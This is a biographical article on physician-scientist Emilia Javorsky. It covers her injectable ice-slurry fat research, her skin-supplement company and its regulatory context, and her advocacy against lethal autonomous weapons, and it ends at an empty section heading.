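# Emilia Javorsky: from physician-scientist to director of the Future of Life Institute's Futures program

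## Medical training and research at the Wellman Center, to 2017

Emilia Javorsky is a physician-scientist who directs the Futures program at the Future of Life Institute (FLI). According to FLI's *Emilia Javorsky MD, MPH*, she leads work on futures that gain the benefits of new technology while limiting its risks. FLI is a non-profit founded in 2014 that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, above all artificial intelligence (AI). FLI's *About us* also lists biotechnology and nuclear technology, and its *Our mission* gives the institute's aim as steering transformative technology toward benefiting life. Javorsky came to this work from medicine. In an April 2026 interview, the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, she described AI policy as a second role she had held for most of a decade.

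### Education and first papers

Javorsky earned a bachelor's degree at Columbia University (2005 to 2008), a master's in public health with a focus on health policy and management at Boston University (2008 to 2010), and a medical degree at the University of Massachusetts in 2014. These dates come from Doximity, an online network for American clinicians. UMass Medical School's *SOM alum Emilia Javorsky on Forbes ‘30 Under 30’ list* confirms the year of the medical degree and puts the master's before it. Long Now Boston's short biography, *Emilia Javorsky*, gives the same order but no years.

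Javorsky's Doximity profile lists a post-doctoral fellowship at Harvard Medical School, dated 2014, directly after her medical degree. It lists no residency, the supervised hospital training that American doctors complete before practicing on their own. When she recalled clinical medicine in the 2026 interview, she mainly described frustration at how few tools doctors have to help people.

In January 2014, while still at the University of Massachusetts, Javorsky drew on her training in health policy in a commentary with Robinson and Kimball, *Evidence-Based Guidelines to Determine Follow-up Intervals*. To examine whether doctors schedule return visits based on evidence or habit, they searched the literature on five common chronic conditions. They found 330 studies, of which eight recommended a specific interval. Most of the intervals that guidelines proposed had no evidence behind them.

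The three then estimated what longer gaps between visits might save for one condition, high blood pressure. Established patients made about 69.6 million visits a year for it, which comes to roughly $4.5 billion at Medicare's rate of $65.30 a visit. Seeing patients once a year instead of every six months would halve the visits and save about $2.3 billion. This estimate assumes that all these patients now come every six months and that nothing goes wrong in the longer gap, so it is better read as an upper limit. The three wrote that research on patients' health had to establish the right intervals first. According to the commentary's contribution statement, Alexa Kimball, a Harvard dermatologist, had the idea, Javorsky and Amanda Robinson gathered the data, and all three drafted the text.

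Javorsky's other early papers were in dermatology. One, in 2012, was on the popularity of different dermatology fellowships, and another, in 2015, was on a rating scale for tracking how patients fare. She joined Rox Anderson's laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital as a research fellow. Anderson leads the hospital's Wellman Center for Photomedicine. Photomedicine uses light, and by extension related physical methods such as heat and cold, to diagnose and treat disease. Much of the center's work is translational research, which turns laboratory findings into treatments or devices for patients. According to her old school, Javorsky led the "invention, development and translation" of new therapies there.

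### Freezing fat through the skin and under it

Anderson's laboratory had already invented cryolipolysis, which destroys fat cells by cooling them to a temperature that other tissue survives. Clinics sell it as CoolSculpting. It works because the lipids in fat cells start to crystallize well above 0 °C, at temperatures where the watery contents of skin and muscle cells are still liquid.

In the conventional treatment, a clinician holds a cold applicator against the skin until the fat underneath cools below about 10 °C. The lipids crystallize and the damaged cells die, largely by apoptosis, or programmed cell death. Savacini, Bueno and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness and Safety of Contrast Cryolipolysis for Subcutaneous-Fat Reduction*, define the treatment by the inflammation of the fat that follows, which they call "cold-induced panniculitis". The inflammation clears away the dead cells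 over weeks or months, and the lymphatic system carries off the fat they release.

Meyer, da Silva and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Cryolipolysis on Abdominal Adiposity*, observed this in one 46-year-old woman who was waiting for abdominal surgery. She had a single 60-minute application below the navel at −5 °C. Ultrasound images over the next 45 days showed the fat layer shrinking, and the tissue that surgeons later removed contained destroyed fat cells in the treated area. This is a single case, but the evidence is unusually direct because treated and untreated tissue from the same person could be compared under a microscope.

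The conventional treatment is limited because all the heat has to leave through the skin. The time heat takes to diffuse through tissue grows roughly with the square of the distance, so fat twice as deep takes about four times as long to cool, and warm blood keeps flowing in meanwhile. A colder applicator would not help, because the skin is always the coldest tissue in the path and would freeze first. According to *Safety and feasibility of selective tongue fat reduction with injected ice‐slurry* (2022), a later study in pigs, surface cooling can take more than 45 minutes to bring fat below 10 °C. Surface cooling can therefore remove only a limited amount of fat in one session, and it cannot reach the deep fat around the organs.

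Javorsky worked with Lilit Garibyan, a dermatologist in the same laboratory, on putting the cold directly into the fat instead. Their coolant was an ice slurry, a sterile mix of small ice particles, salt water and glycerol that can pass through a needle. Massachusetts General Hospital's *‘Coolsculpting’ inventors develop new non-surgical method for targeting fat* (2020) compares its texture to slush. Because heat no longer has to cross the skin, depth is limited only by how far the needle can reach.

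Ice is what makes a small injection worthwhile. Melting one gram of it takes about 334 joules, as much as warming a gram of liquid water by 80 °C, and while the ice melts the mixture hardly warms at all. Take 30 g of slurry with 40 percent ice, and treat it as pure water for simplicity:

- The ice weighs 30 g × 0.40 = 12 g.
- Melting it absorbs 12 g × 334 J/g ≈ 4,000 J, or 4 kJ, while the slurry stays near freezing.
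- The same 30 g as ice-cold liquid would absorb only about 1.3 kJ in warming from 0 °C to 10 °C, and its temperature would rise from the first moment.

In perfectly insulated tissue, 4 kJ would cool roughly 60 g of fat from body temperature to 10 °C. Living tissue is not insulated, so the real amount is much lower. The salt and glycerol also change these figures somewhat by lowering the slurry's freezing point. The slurry in a 2025 Boston University thesis, *Characterization and optimization of ice-slurry injection through intravascular catheters*, was between −5 °C and −9 °C.

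### The pig study

Garibyan, Javorsky and their colleagues tested the idea in pigs and published the results in January 2020 in the journal *Plastic and Reconstructive Surgery*. They injected slurries with 20 percent and 40 percent ice into the fat under the skin. Control sites received the same volume of melted slurry, which separated the effect of the ice from that of the needle, the fluid and the glycerol. The team followed the sites for up to eight weeks with ultrasound and photographs, and examined tissue under the microscope.

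The fat shrank gradually over several weeks after a single injection. At the strongest dose, the fat layer became 55 ± 6 percent thinner than at the control sites (p < 0.001). The team saw no scarring and no damage to skin or muscle.

The 55 percent figure is the best of three results. HospiMedica's *Injected Ice Slurry Reduces Subcutaneous Adipose Tissues* (2020), a trade report on the paper, also gives the figures for the lower doses. The table lists them with the amount of ice in each dose, counting a milliliter of slurry as a gram.

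| Slurry injected | Ice content | Ice, roughly | Heat absorbed in melting | Reduction in fat thickness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mL | 40% | 12 g | 4 kJ | about 55% |
| 15 mL | 40% | 6 g | 2 kJ | 25.3% |
| 30 mL | 20% | 6 g | 2 kJ | 16.7% |

Garibyan concluded that fat loss depends mainly on the volume of ice. The figures fit that, though not perfectly. Halving the ice cut the effect by more than half both times, and when two groups received equal amounts of ice, the smaller, more concentrated injection removed more fat. That difference could be noise, or concentration could also matter, for instance because a large volume of thin slurry spreads its cold over too much tissue to kill many cells.

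The amounts were also small. HospiMedica reported that the strongest group lost 2.6 cubic centimeters of fat, about half a teaspoon, so "55 percent" describes the thinning of a small patch. The pigs were young, and part of the difference between treated and untreated areas came from untreated fat growing. According to MDedge, Garibyan later told a medical conference that treated areas lost about 40 to 50 percent of their fat while fat in the controls increased by 60 percent. Those figures would put the treated areas more than 60 percent below the controls, so they presumably rest on a different measurement from the published 55 percent.

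One reviewer of the paper, quoted in the hospital's announcement, thought the treatment could become one of the most common cosmetic procedures in plastic surgery. Peter Henderson, a plastic surgeon at Mount Sinai in New York, told Practical Dermatology for *Move Over CoolSculpting* that he wanted more studies in humans before drawing any firm conclusion. Henderson's caution seems more justified, since the study was done in pigs. A first trial in people followed. *Acute Renal Failure following Novel Subcutaneous Fat Reduction with Injected Ice Slurry*, by McMahan, Dehbozorgi and colleagues (2021), describes a patient whose kidneys failed after an injection of this general kind.

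### Who invented it

Garibyan was the lead author of the pig study. The hospital's announcement lists Javorsky second among the other authors, after Sara Moradi Tuchayi, and names Anderson separately as a co-author. The Harvard Gazette's *Super cool way to lose fat* carries the same announcement, with a disclosure that Javorsky and three of her co-authors, Anderson, William Farinelli and Garibyan, were inventors on patents owned by the hospital and had received part of a license fee. By then Javorsky worked for Arctic Fox Biomedical, the company that had licensed the invention.

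Later accounts give most of the credit to Garibyan. The Armenian Mirror-Spectator calls the injectable ice her invention and says she did all of the pre-clinical work, and the Wellman Center for Photomedicine's *Investigator* profile of Garibyan calls her the inventor of the cooling technology. The patents are better evidence of who invented it, since American law requires a patent to name everyone who contributed to the claimed invention. They support calling Javorsky a co-inventor, but they don't show how much of the idea was hers. The series of papers on the ice's medical uses is clearly more Garibyan's work than anyone else's.

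### The Forbes list and other honors

In 2017, three years before the pig data appeared, *Forbes* named Javorsky, then 28, in the Healthcare section of its "30 Under 30", a list of 600 young people in 20 fields. UMass Medical School reported that the magazine credited her with developing, with Garibyan, a biocompatible coolant for removing fat from any part of the body with minimal intervention. Becker's Hospital Review's *30 healthcare leaders on Forbes’ 30 Under 30 list*, which does not include Garibyan, describes Javorsky's entry in more medical terms, as an effort to freeze fat in the hope of treating sleep apnea and type 2 diabetes.

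The medical uses followed from the same property of the slurry, its selective effect on tissue rich in lipids:

- **Sleep apnea.** Fat at the base of the tongue can narrow the airway during sleep. In the 2022 pig study, slurry held tongue tissue below 10 °C for more than ten minutes without making the airway swell. The study was small and did not measure how much fat the animals lost.
- **Type 2 diabetes.** Fat around the organs raises the risk of metabolic disease, and surgery to remove it is too invasive to be practical. Moradi Tuchayi, Khachatryan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective reduction of visceral adipose tissue with injectable ice slurry*, treated such fat in obese mice and rats, which tolerated the injections well. Javorsky was not an author.
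- **Nerve pain.** Many nerve fibers have a fatty sheath, myelin, which cold can damage and so interrupt pain signals. UMass Medical School mentioned this use in 2017 as still under investigation.

When the *Forbes* list came out, the diabetes and apnea treatments were proposals. Six years later, researchers were still studying the diabetes idea in mice and rats.

The dates of Javorsky's other honors are less clear. FLI's biography lists her, without years, as a former Fulbright-Schuman scholar to the European Union, a Global Shaper of the World Economic Forum and a Young Pioneer of the World Frontiers Forum. The Wyss Institute's *Emilia Javorsky, M.D., M.P.H*, from the Harvard bioengineering institute where she mentors new ventures, lists the first two, also without years. Only FLI's biography mentions the Young Pioneer title. The Fulbright-Schuman program has funded exchanges between the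 United States and Europe since 1991. Fulbright Schuman's *Grantees* goes back only to 2022–23 and does not include her, which suggests she received the award earlier.

### Her view of technology in 2017

UMass Medical School marked the *Forbes* listing by publishing remarks from Javorsky, which are the best record of how she thought about technology before she worked on its risks. The school wrote that she had gone into translational research to understand how science and technology could solve "fundamentally human problems". She hoped for a "positive feedback loop of innovation", in which practical solutions free people for a more thoughtful and creative life. She was also helping to develop a curriculum to teach clinicians how to invent, starting from problems they meet in their work. The curriculum was probably connected with the Magic Wand Initiative, a similar program that Garibyan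 co-founded and directs.

Javorsky said that biology was producing breakthroughs ever faster and that an increasingly complicated health system had to absorb them. This would take strategic use of technology, she said, both to turn findings into therapies and to improve the system itself. Her short remarks treat technology as the remedy throughout and do not mention AI, though one would not expect misgivings in a celebratory notice from her old school.

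## Two companies: a skin supplement and an injectable coolant, 2018 to 2021

After the *Forbes* listing, Javorsky worked on a gummy for the skin and the injectable ice slurry from Massachusetts General Hospital. Under American law, the gummy counted as a dietary supplement, which a company may sell without first proving that it works. The slurry still needed trials in people.

### A fern extract in a gummy

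Javorsky founded the supplement company in January 2018 with Chris Tolles, a designer and entrepreneur. Its first product, Sundots, was an amber, cone-shaped gummy with 240 mg of *Polypodium leucotomos*, a fern from Central and South America. The company suggested one gummy each morning and a second at midday when the sun was strong.

Javorsky told the retailer Scentbird in an interview, *Eat your way to fabulous skin with Sundaily*, that dermatology had good evidence for some edible ingredients but that the products on sale did not reflect it. The first gummy took about nine months to develop. The team compared suppliers with the help of outside laboratories, including one at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, and then worked on hiding the taste of the fern.

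The founders launched Sundots on the crowdfunding site Indiegogo. On March 26, 2018, Sundots (2018) announced that more than 500 backers had contributed over $80,000. That is roughly $160 each, and a month's supply started at $35, so many backers must have ordered several months' worth. NutraIngredients' *Sundots sun-protective daily gummies 'not a replacement' to sunscreen, says CEO* (2018) gave a total of $190,000 in September. Both figures could be right, because the campaign had almost two weeks left at the time of the March announcement. By September a bottle cost $50, or $29 with a monthly subscription.

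In the March announcement, Javorsky said that people often apply sunscreen badly and that some brands fall short of the protection factor on the label. American sunscreens are also often weak against UVA, the longer-wave ultraviolet light that ages the skin, and do not stop the aging effects of visible light. The fern extract was supposed to "help fill the gaps" from the inside. It acts as an antioxidant, neutralizing free radicals, the reactive molecules that form in skin under ultraviolet light.

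Sunscreen keeps light out of the skin, while an antioxidant can only limit the damage after light enters. Even by the company's own account, the gummy could therefore only supplement sunscreen. Javorsky told Scentbird that it was "not a replacement for sunscreen", and her co-founder Tolles recommended combining it with sunscreen and protective clothing. Refinery29 (2018) corrected an article that had implied the gummies were a substitute.

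### What the human studies support

Tolles told NutraIngredients that at least 19 human studies covered the extract's effect on skin damage from radiation. Refinery29 counted five clinical studies of its protective effect cited on the company's website, with 50 participants in all. Trials that average ten people can detect a large, short-term effect, but they can't show that people who take the extract every day get fewer sunburns over a summer, let alone fewer skin cancers.

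Reviews of the research list a wide range of possible benefits. Berman, Ellis and Elmets (2016), in *Polypodium Leucotomos*, listed reports that the fern helps to prevent sunburn, squamous cell carcinoma (a skin cancer) and polymorphic light eruption (an itchy rash set off by sunlight), and that it benefits people with eczema, psoriasis and vitiligo. Zundell, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *The Utility of Oral Polypodium Leucotomos Extract for Dermatologic Diseases*, described its use against skin aging and skin cancer, and said that it may help alongside other treatments for several of the same diseases. Joshua Zeichner, a dermatologist, told Refinery29 that the extract gives some protection against UVA in people with sun allergies. This narrower claim seems a fairer summary of what such small trials can establish.

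None of the five trials tested Sundots. Adam Friedman, another dermatologist, told Refinery29 that most of the supportive data belonged to Heliocare, a competing supplement, and that applying them to a different product was "extremely misleading". Zeichner agreed that the effect depends on the formulation and wanted to see clinical trials.

This objection is strong because two extracts of the same weight can contain different amounts of the active compounds, and the body may absorb less from a gummy than from a capsule. Javorsky told Scentbird that every ingredient must have published human studies behind it and be hard to get from food, but those criteria apply to each ingredient, not to the finished gummy. The laboratory checks on suppliers help with the quality of the extract, but not with absorption.

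### The FDA's warnings about sun-protection pills

On May 18, 2018, about two months after the launch, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced warning letters to four companies that sold pills for sun protection. CBS News' *FDA warns consumers not to use sunscreen pills* named the products as Advanced Skin Brightening Formula, Sunsafe Rx, Solaricare and Sunergetic. Sundots was not among them. FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb said that no pill or capsule could replace sunscreen. He accused such companies of "misleading consumers, and putting people at risk" in a statement quoted in NutraIngredients-USA's *Sunscreen supplements* (2018).

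The letters were based on what the companies claimed, because under American law a supplement becomes a drug when its maker markets it to prevent or treat a disease, and no one may sell a new drug without the FDA's approval. According to Nutritional Outlook, the agency does allow sun-protection claims for sunscreens applied to the skin, because it regulates those as over-the-counter drugs and keeps a list of permitted ingredients.

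Two of the letters are relevant to Sundots:

- **Solaricare** contained only one ingredient, the same fern. In FDA's *Pharmacy Direct, PDU MARCS-CMS 548625* (2018), the agency objected to a claim that people used the fern to treat psoriasis, eczema and sunburn. Sundots did not market its gummy as a treatment for skin diseases.
- **Sunsafe Rx** is the closer match in wording. Its maker offered it as an alternative to sunscreen, which Sundots never did. But in FDA's *Napa Valley Bioscience MARCS-CMS 548342* (2018), the agency also objected to much milder phrases, such as "Help skin naturally defend against sun damage" on the label.

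The March announcement for Sundots said the fern could "enhance the skin's natural ability to fight the harmful effects of sun", which is hard to distinguish from the Sunsafe Rx label. Tolles answered the FDA's criticism by repeating that Sundots did not replace sunscreen. This addressed Gottlieb's worry about safety but not the legal point, since the agency objected to the claims of protection themselves. Still, the FDA judged Sunsafe Rx on a long list of claims, some of them far bolder, and it made no finding about Sundots. It had reviewed both companies' websites in March 2018, when Sundots was still taking advance orders, so the product may have been too new to attract attention.

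### Sundaily and the sale to Grove

By September 2019 the company was called Sundaily. Neither retailers at the time nor the trade press that covered its sale explained the new name. The marketing had changed too. Annmarie, a skin care retailer, presented the gummies as protection from "day-to-day stressors like sun, smog, and even stress". The company may have moved away from sun protection alone out of caution after the FDA's letters, or because it wanted to sell a wider range. It now had a second gummy, The Back Up, with astaxanthin, an antioxidant from algae. The fern gummy had become The Base Layer, with added vitamin D3.

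Javorsky, the company's chief scientific officer, emphasized prevention. In Kari Gran's *Sundaily In A Daily Gummy* (2019), an interview for another skin care company, she attributed 80 to 90 percent of preventable skin aging to ultraviolet light, mostly from everyday exposure rather than days at the beach. She also advised getting nutrients from food where possible. Her interviewer reported that neither of them believed in a single "magic pill" for young skin. The retailers made stronger claims, with Annmarie promising that The Back Up would visibly reduce deep wrinkles and age spots.

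Grove Collaborative, an online retailer that sells household and personal care products by subscription, bought Sundaily in 2020. According to CosmeticsDesign's *Ingestible skin care brand Sundaily acquired by Grove Collaborative*, the business moved from Cambridge, Massachusetts, to San Francisco, and both founders became advisers on the transition and new products. GCI Magazine's *Grove Collective Acquires Sundaily* added that both firms were certified B Corporations, which means they met an outside body's social and environmental standards. Neither outlet reported a price. Javorsky said at the time that the company was committed to ingredients with "published, peer-reviewed, human data".

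### Arctic Fox and the first trial in people

Javorsky's other company, Arctic Fox Biomedical, was older. According to *Arctic Fox Biomedical, Inc*, an entry in the investment database Preqin, Christopher Velis and Karen Miller Gillis founded it in Cambridge in 2016 as part of the Miraki Innovation group. The company licensed the hospital's patent on the ice slurry, and Javorsky led its translational research.

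The pig study had shown that the slurry could thin fat without harming the skin, but not that the method would work in people. Human fat differs from pig fat in structure and in how saturated its lipids are, so the same dose might not cool it enough. Nobody knew whether the icy slurry would pass reliably through a needle into human tissue. Cold injections might also hurt more than warm ones, or they might hurt less because cold can numb.

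Kandula, Javorsky and colleagues (2021) reported the first trial in the journal *Plastic and Reconstructive Surgery – Global Open*. They recruited 12 people waiting for an abdominoplasty, an operation that removes loose skin and fat from the belly, and injected only tissue that a surgeon was going to cut out. This limited the risk to the volunteers and let the researchers examine treated fat under a microscope.

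The team marked four two-inch squares on the belly of each of the first six people. It injected slurry with about 30 percent ice into three squares and melted slurry into the fourth as a control, in random order. The first person got 10 ml in each square, the second 20 ml and the third 30 ml. Once the third had gone two weeks without trouble, three more people received 30 ml per square in quick succession. The last six received between 80 and 240 ml over larger areas so that the team could try different needles, depths and patterns.

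The aim was to cool the skin over the injection to below 10 °C, cold enough for cryolipolysis. The fat underneath would be colder still. The table lists the lowest skin temperatures, the amount of ice in each dose and the heat it absorbs. The last two are estimated as for the pig study.

| Slurry in one site | Ice, roughly | Heat absorbed in melting | Lowest skin temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ml | 3 g | 1 kJ | 12.5 °C |
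| 20 ml | 6 g | 2 kJ | 4.7 °C |
| 30 ml | 9 g | 3 kJ | 2.4 °C |
| 160 ml (larger site) | 48 g | 16 kJ | −1.7 °C |

The 20 ml dose reached the target, but the 10 ml dose did not. The skin of the person who received 20 ml stayed below 10 °C for at least 19 minutes, and earlier work on surface cooling suggests that 10 to 25 minutes is necessary. Even the 10 ml sites later looked inflamed on ultrasound, as cold-damaged fat does, which suggests that the fat there got colder than the skin above it.

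Pain averaged 1.9 out of 10 for the slurry and 1.3 for the control, a difference that was not statistically significant, although one person's average was 5. Nearly everyone had bruises, and redness and swelling were common. All side effects cleared up by the end of the study, and none was serious. The team obtained treated tissue from two people, 15 and 20 weeks after the injection. A pathologist who did not know which samples had received slurry found shrunken clusters of fat cells and thickened fibers between them in the treated fat but not in the controls.

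### Feasible, but not yet shown to work

The trial mainly tested whether doctors could deliver the slurry, and it showed that they could. They injected at least 90 percent of the planned amount in all 12 people. The evidence that the treatment removes a useful amount of fat is much weaker. Only three people received the same dose in the same way and had their fat measured for comparison. The best result among them was a fat layer 29 percent thinner, which is encouraging because it lies between the pig results for slightly less ice and slightly more.

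The choice of volunteers also made it impossible to judge any change in appearance. People who need an abdominoplasty have so much loose skin and fat that a small change hardly shows, and the surgeon then removes the treated area. Kandula and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and called for a larger study in people who would normally choose cryolipolysis.

Twelve people are also too few to establish safety. If a treatment seriously harmed 22 percent of patients, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that none of the 12 was harmed. A trial of this size would probably miss a rare event such as the kidney failure that McMahan and colleagues described in the same year, which followed an injection of ice slurry.

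Arctic Fox paid for the whole trial. Javorsky was its employee, owned a share of the company and earned royalties on patents it had licensed. Two of her three co-authors, the surgeon William Austen and the dermatologist Michael Kaminer, were paid consultants who also owned shares. Only Prasanthi Kandula, the lead author, declared no financial interest. Thermal images and blinded tissue samples leave little room for bias, but the doctors' grading of side effects leaves more, so an independent trial would add considerably to the evidence.

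### Later results for the slurry

In MDedge's *‘Cool’ way of eradicating fat a promising therapy for many medical conditions* (2022), Lilit Garibyan, who led the pig study, said that the FDA had not approved the slurry and that it needed more research. She also reported that a single injection had removed about 30 percent of the fat around pigs' hearts. In a study of abdominal fat in rodents the following year, Moradi Tuchayi and colleagues found that treated mice weighed less than the controls after 28 days, but the difference did not last while the mice stayed on a fatty diet.

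The slurry now seems to be furthest along as a treatment for pain, which a different company, Brixton Biosciences, is developing. Garibyan holds shares in Brixton. In *Neural Ice Technology for Treatment of Pain*, the company reported significant pain relief in a first study of 16 patients. The FDA gave the product "breakthrough" status in October 2023, which speeds up review but is not approval. Clinical Trials Arena put the response rate at 94 percent, which would be 15 of the 16, and reported that Brixton had raised $33 million. Tundra Space's registry entry, *Injectable Cold Energy Therapy for the Management of Chronic Pain*, lists a randomized trial that has finished recruiting people with knee arthritis.

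Less is known about Arctic Fox. Preqin lists it as an early-stage company that raised $50 million from unnamed investors in November 2022. The patent list in Trea's *Miraki Innovation Think Tank LLC* includes a February 2024 patent on making slurry, so the group was still adding to its rights to the technology then.

### Mentoring at the Wyss Institute

Javorsky also advises other inventors at Harvard's Wyss Institute as a member of its Mentor Hive. The program pairs the institute's research teams with investors, founders and regulatory experts who help them start companies and bring inventions to market. The Wyss Institute lists her specialties as medical technology, the design of animal studies and clinical trials, clinical development and early validation. She had helped take the slurry through those stages while also campaigning against autonomous weapons.

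## Campaigning against autonomous weapons, 2019 to 2024

Javorsky came to AI policy through Scientists Against Inhumane Weapons, a group in Watertown, Massachusetts, which she founded, according to *Why Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the Future of Life Institute's notes to an April 2019 podcast episode. She worked there on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack human targets without direct human involvement in the decision. States had discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty. Thousands of AI researchers had called for a ban in 2015, and Javorsky wanted doctors to join them.

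On March 13, 2019, health professionals published an open letter calling for an international ban on autonomous weapons. FLI hosted the letter and checked the signatures, and Javorsky handled questions about it. The signatories warned that these weapons could pick out and kill members of a chosen group while the attacker stayed anonymous. They also warned that the weapons would be cheap and easy to mass-produce, so terrorists and despots could get them, and a few people could kill very many. The signatories also objected on principle to letting an algorithm decide to take a life.

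The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2019) lists 276 signatories. The equivalent letter from AI and robotics researchers has 34,378, according to the institute's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Some doctors clearly supported a ban, but these numbers are little evidence that the profession took up the cause.

### The argument in the BMJ

Twelve days after the letter, Javorsky, Tegmark and Helfand (2019) made a fuller case in *Lethal autonomous weapons*, an editorial in the British medical journal *BMJ*. Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of FLI. Ira Helfand represented International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. The journal had not commissioned the editorial but sent it to outside reviewers.

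The three defined a lethal autonomous weapon as any system that can pick a target and start using potentially lethal force without a human directly supervising it or taking part in the decision. Their definition excludes remotely piloted drones because a person checks, "at least in theory", that each target is legitimate.

This definition covers more than the future weapons they had in mind. The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the 1980s, can circle over an area for up to nine hours and dive onto any radar it detects, as James Vincent explained in a Verge article that Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Nobody approves the individual target, and the explosion can kill the radar's crew. Read literally, the definition means that lethal autonomous weapons had existed for decades, though AI added the prospect of machines that recognize people.

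Javorsky and her co-authors worried most about the spread of autonomous weapons. They argued that once developed, the weapons could be made quickly, cheaply and in large numbers, and would soon reach black markets. Without human operators, an attacker can launch as many drones as it can afford, whereas 100 pilots can fly only about 100 at a time.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described an extreme case in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person at close range with three grams of explosive, and a shipping container could hold a million such quadcopters. Together they would carry only three tonnes of explosive, so they would be lethal almost entirely because of accurate aim. Russell called this scenario speculative, and it does not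 account for any defenses.

The editorial also claims, less convincingly, that the weapons would become more lethal with use as their algorithms gained more data. When a drone explodes on its target, the strike can improve the algorithms only if the drone sends data back first and someone retrains the software.

The campaign involved doctors in particular because of their record in earlier campaigns. Helfand's organization had worked with the World Medical Association, the International Council of Nurses, the Red Cross and others to draw attention to what nuclear war does to people. This work helped to bring about the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states adopted in 2017. Javorsky and colleagues attributed the success to doctors' moral authority and their credibility on the effects of war on health. However, no country with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty.

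They also cited nuclear weapons as a reason to act early. They wrote that a class of weapon is extremely difficult to eliminate once armies use it, and that the threat of nuclear war was growing despite the non-proliferation treaty. Autonomous weapons could also spread from armies to police forces and criminals.

The argument for acting early still seems right, though weapons have been banned after countries had built them. Russell points out that President Richard Nixon renounced America's biological weapons in 1969 and that an international ban followed. But Nixon had concluded that those weapons would make the country less safe. Armies would probably be more reluctant to give up a cheap weapon that had worked in battle.

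### The comparison with medical AI

The editorial compares decisions to kill with decisions about medical treatment. In June 2018 the American Medical Association had adopted its first policy on AI, which used the term "augmented" intelligence to stress that software should support human decisions. Javorsky and colleagues wrote that human decision-makers can take account of ambiguity, anomalies, weak data and context. They asked how replacing human judgment in decisions to kill could be justified if doctors maintain that an algorithm can't replace a human in treating patients.

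A mistaken killing is at least as bad as a mistaken treatment, and nobody can reverse it, which supports the inference from medicine to weapons. But the inference also depends on why doctors want a human in charge. If the reason is that software misses context, the objection holds only while that remains true. A weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers would then be acceptable, and software may outperform soldiers under fire more easily than it outperforms a doctor who has time to order another test.

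Doctors don't insist on human judgment in every case, either. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock on its own, because the patient could die waiting for a doctor. Doctors accept this because the task is narrow, the device is well tested and the patient has agreed to it. Some weapons might meet the first two conditions, such as a ship's system for shooting down missiles. A weapon that targets people can't meet the third, because those people haven't agreed to it and don't benefit from it.

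A ban on machines that kill people does not follow from medical policy alone. It also requires the principle, stated directly in the open letter, that a human should take responsibility for each decision to kill. Someone who accepts that principle does not need the comparison with medicine, though it may help persuade doctors.

Keeping a human involved would not guarantee good judgment either. The editorial supported requiring "meaningful human control" of all weapons, but the Future of Life Institute podcast notes cite psychological research suggesting that people rely too much on machines, especially in emergencies. An operator with a few seconds to approve a target chosen by software may add very little judgment.

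### The case against a ban

Kathleen McKendrick, a British Army major and visiting fellow at the think tank Chatham House, argued in the World Economic Forum's *Banning autonomous weapons is not the answer* that existing law is enough. The law requires someone to judge, before an attack, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. McKendrick argued that only a moral agent can make that judgment, so the law already rules out weapons that would replace it. She added that commanders would not want unpredictable weapons anyway.

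*Banning Autonomous Weapons*, a scholarly essay, takes a similar view, that fully autonomous weapons are inherently unlawful, but supports a ban. If that view is correct, law-abiding states would give up little under a treaty, which would also bind states that now interpret the law differently. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants new rules, partly to clarify how the existing ones apply.

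A more serious objection is that autonomous weapons could spare civilians. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, reviewed this argument in a 2013 report that Rešlová excerpts. Its supporters say the weapons should be judged against human soldiers, who often behave badly. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed building an "ethical governor" into military robots to keep them within the laws of war. Heyns noted that armies might even have a duty to use such machines if they complied with those laws better than people do.

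Russell replied in Issues in Science and Technology that this argument assumes armies would use autonomous weapons much as they use piloted drones. Civilian deaths depend on the number of strikes as well as the deaths in each. If a new weapon halved the deaths per strike but was so cheap that armies struck three times as often, total deaths would rise by 50 percent. Nobody knows what the real figures would be, but better aim alone clearly does not guarantee fewer civilian deaths. Russell thinks campaigners made a strategic mistake by concentrating on accidental deaths, because this draws attention away from the danger of deliberate mass killing. The BMJ editorial also used the argument about accidental deaths.

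It is also doubtful whether a ban would hold. Military powers fear that their rivals would build the weapons anyway, and cheating would be hard to detect. The drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge that a drone looks exactly the same whether it attacks autonomously or under manual control. An army could break the ban by changing only the software on a permitted weapon.

Campaigners answer that the bans on chemical and biological weapons have been quite effective, which Russell attributes partly to their moral simplicity. But the biological weapons ban did not stop the Soviet Union from running a large secret program after it joined the treaty.

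In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of a ban to his house in Boston, where they considered a narrower rule that would set a minimum weight and explosive charge for autonomous weapons. It would rule out swarms of tiny drones aimed at people but allow autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft. Such a rule might be easier to enforce than a ban, because inspectors can weigh a drone more easily than they can establish how its software will behave. The St. Petersburg Declaration of 1868 set a precedent by banning exploding projectiles below 400 grams. Russell considered such a rule better than nothing, but feared that it would concede the principle that machines may decide whom to kill.

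### Joining FLI

Javorsky was already working closely with FLI when she wrote the editorial, but she was not yet listed as FLI staff. Kumar (2019), in *FLI March, 2019 Newsletter*, gave her affiliation as Scientists Against Inhumane Weapons and Tegmark's as FLI. By January 2021 she was part of the FLI team and spoke on its podcast about being a co-champion of the UN Secretary-General's effort on digital cooperation (Future of Life Institute, 2021). She probably joined between April 2019 and the end of 2020. Neither the newsletter nor the podcast notes gives an exact date or her first title.

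Her role is clearer by December 2021, when Jones (2021), in *Special Newsletter*, described her as heading FLI's policy and advocacy on lethal autonomous weapons. Long Now Boston lists her as an advocate with both FLI and Scientists Against Inhumane Weapons. She was still involved in medical research, and the first human trial of her injectable coolant was published in 2021.

### From "not too late" to "they exist"

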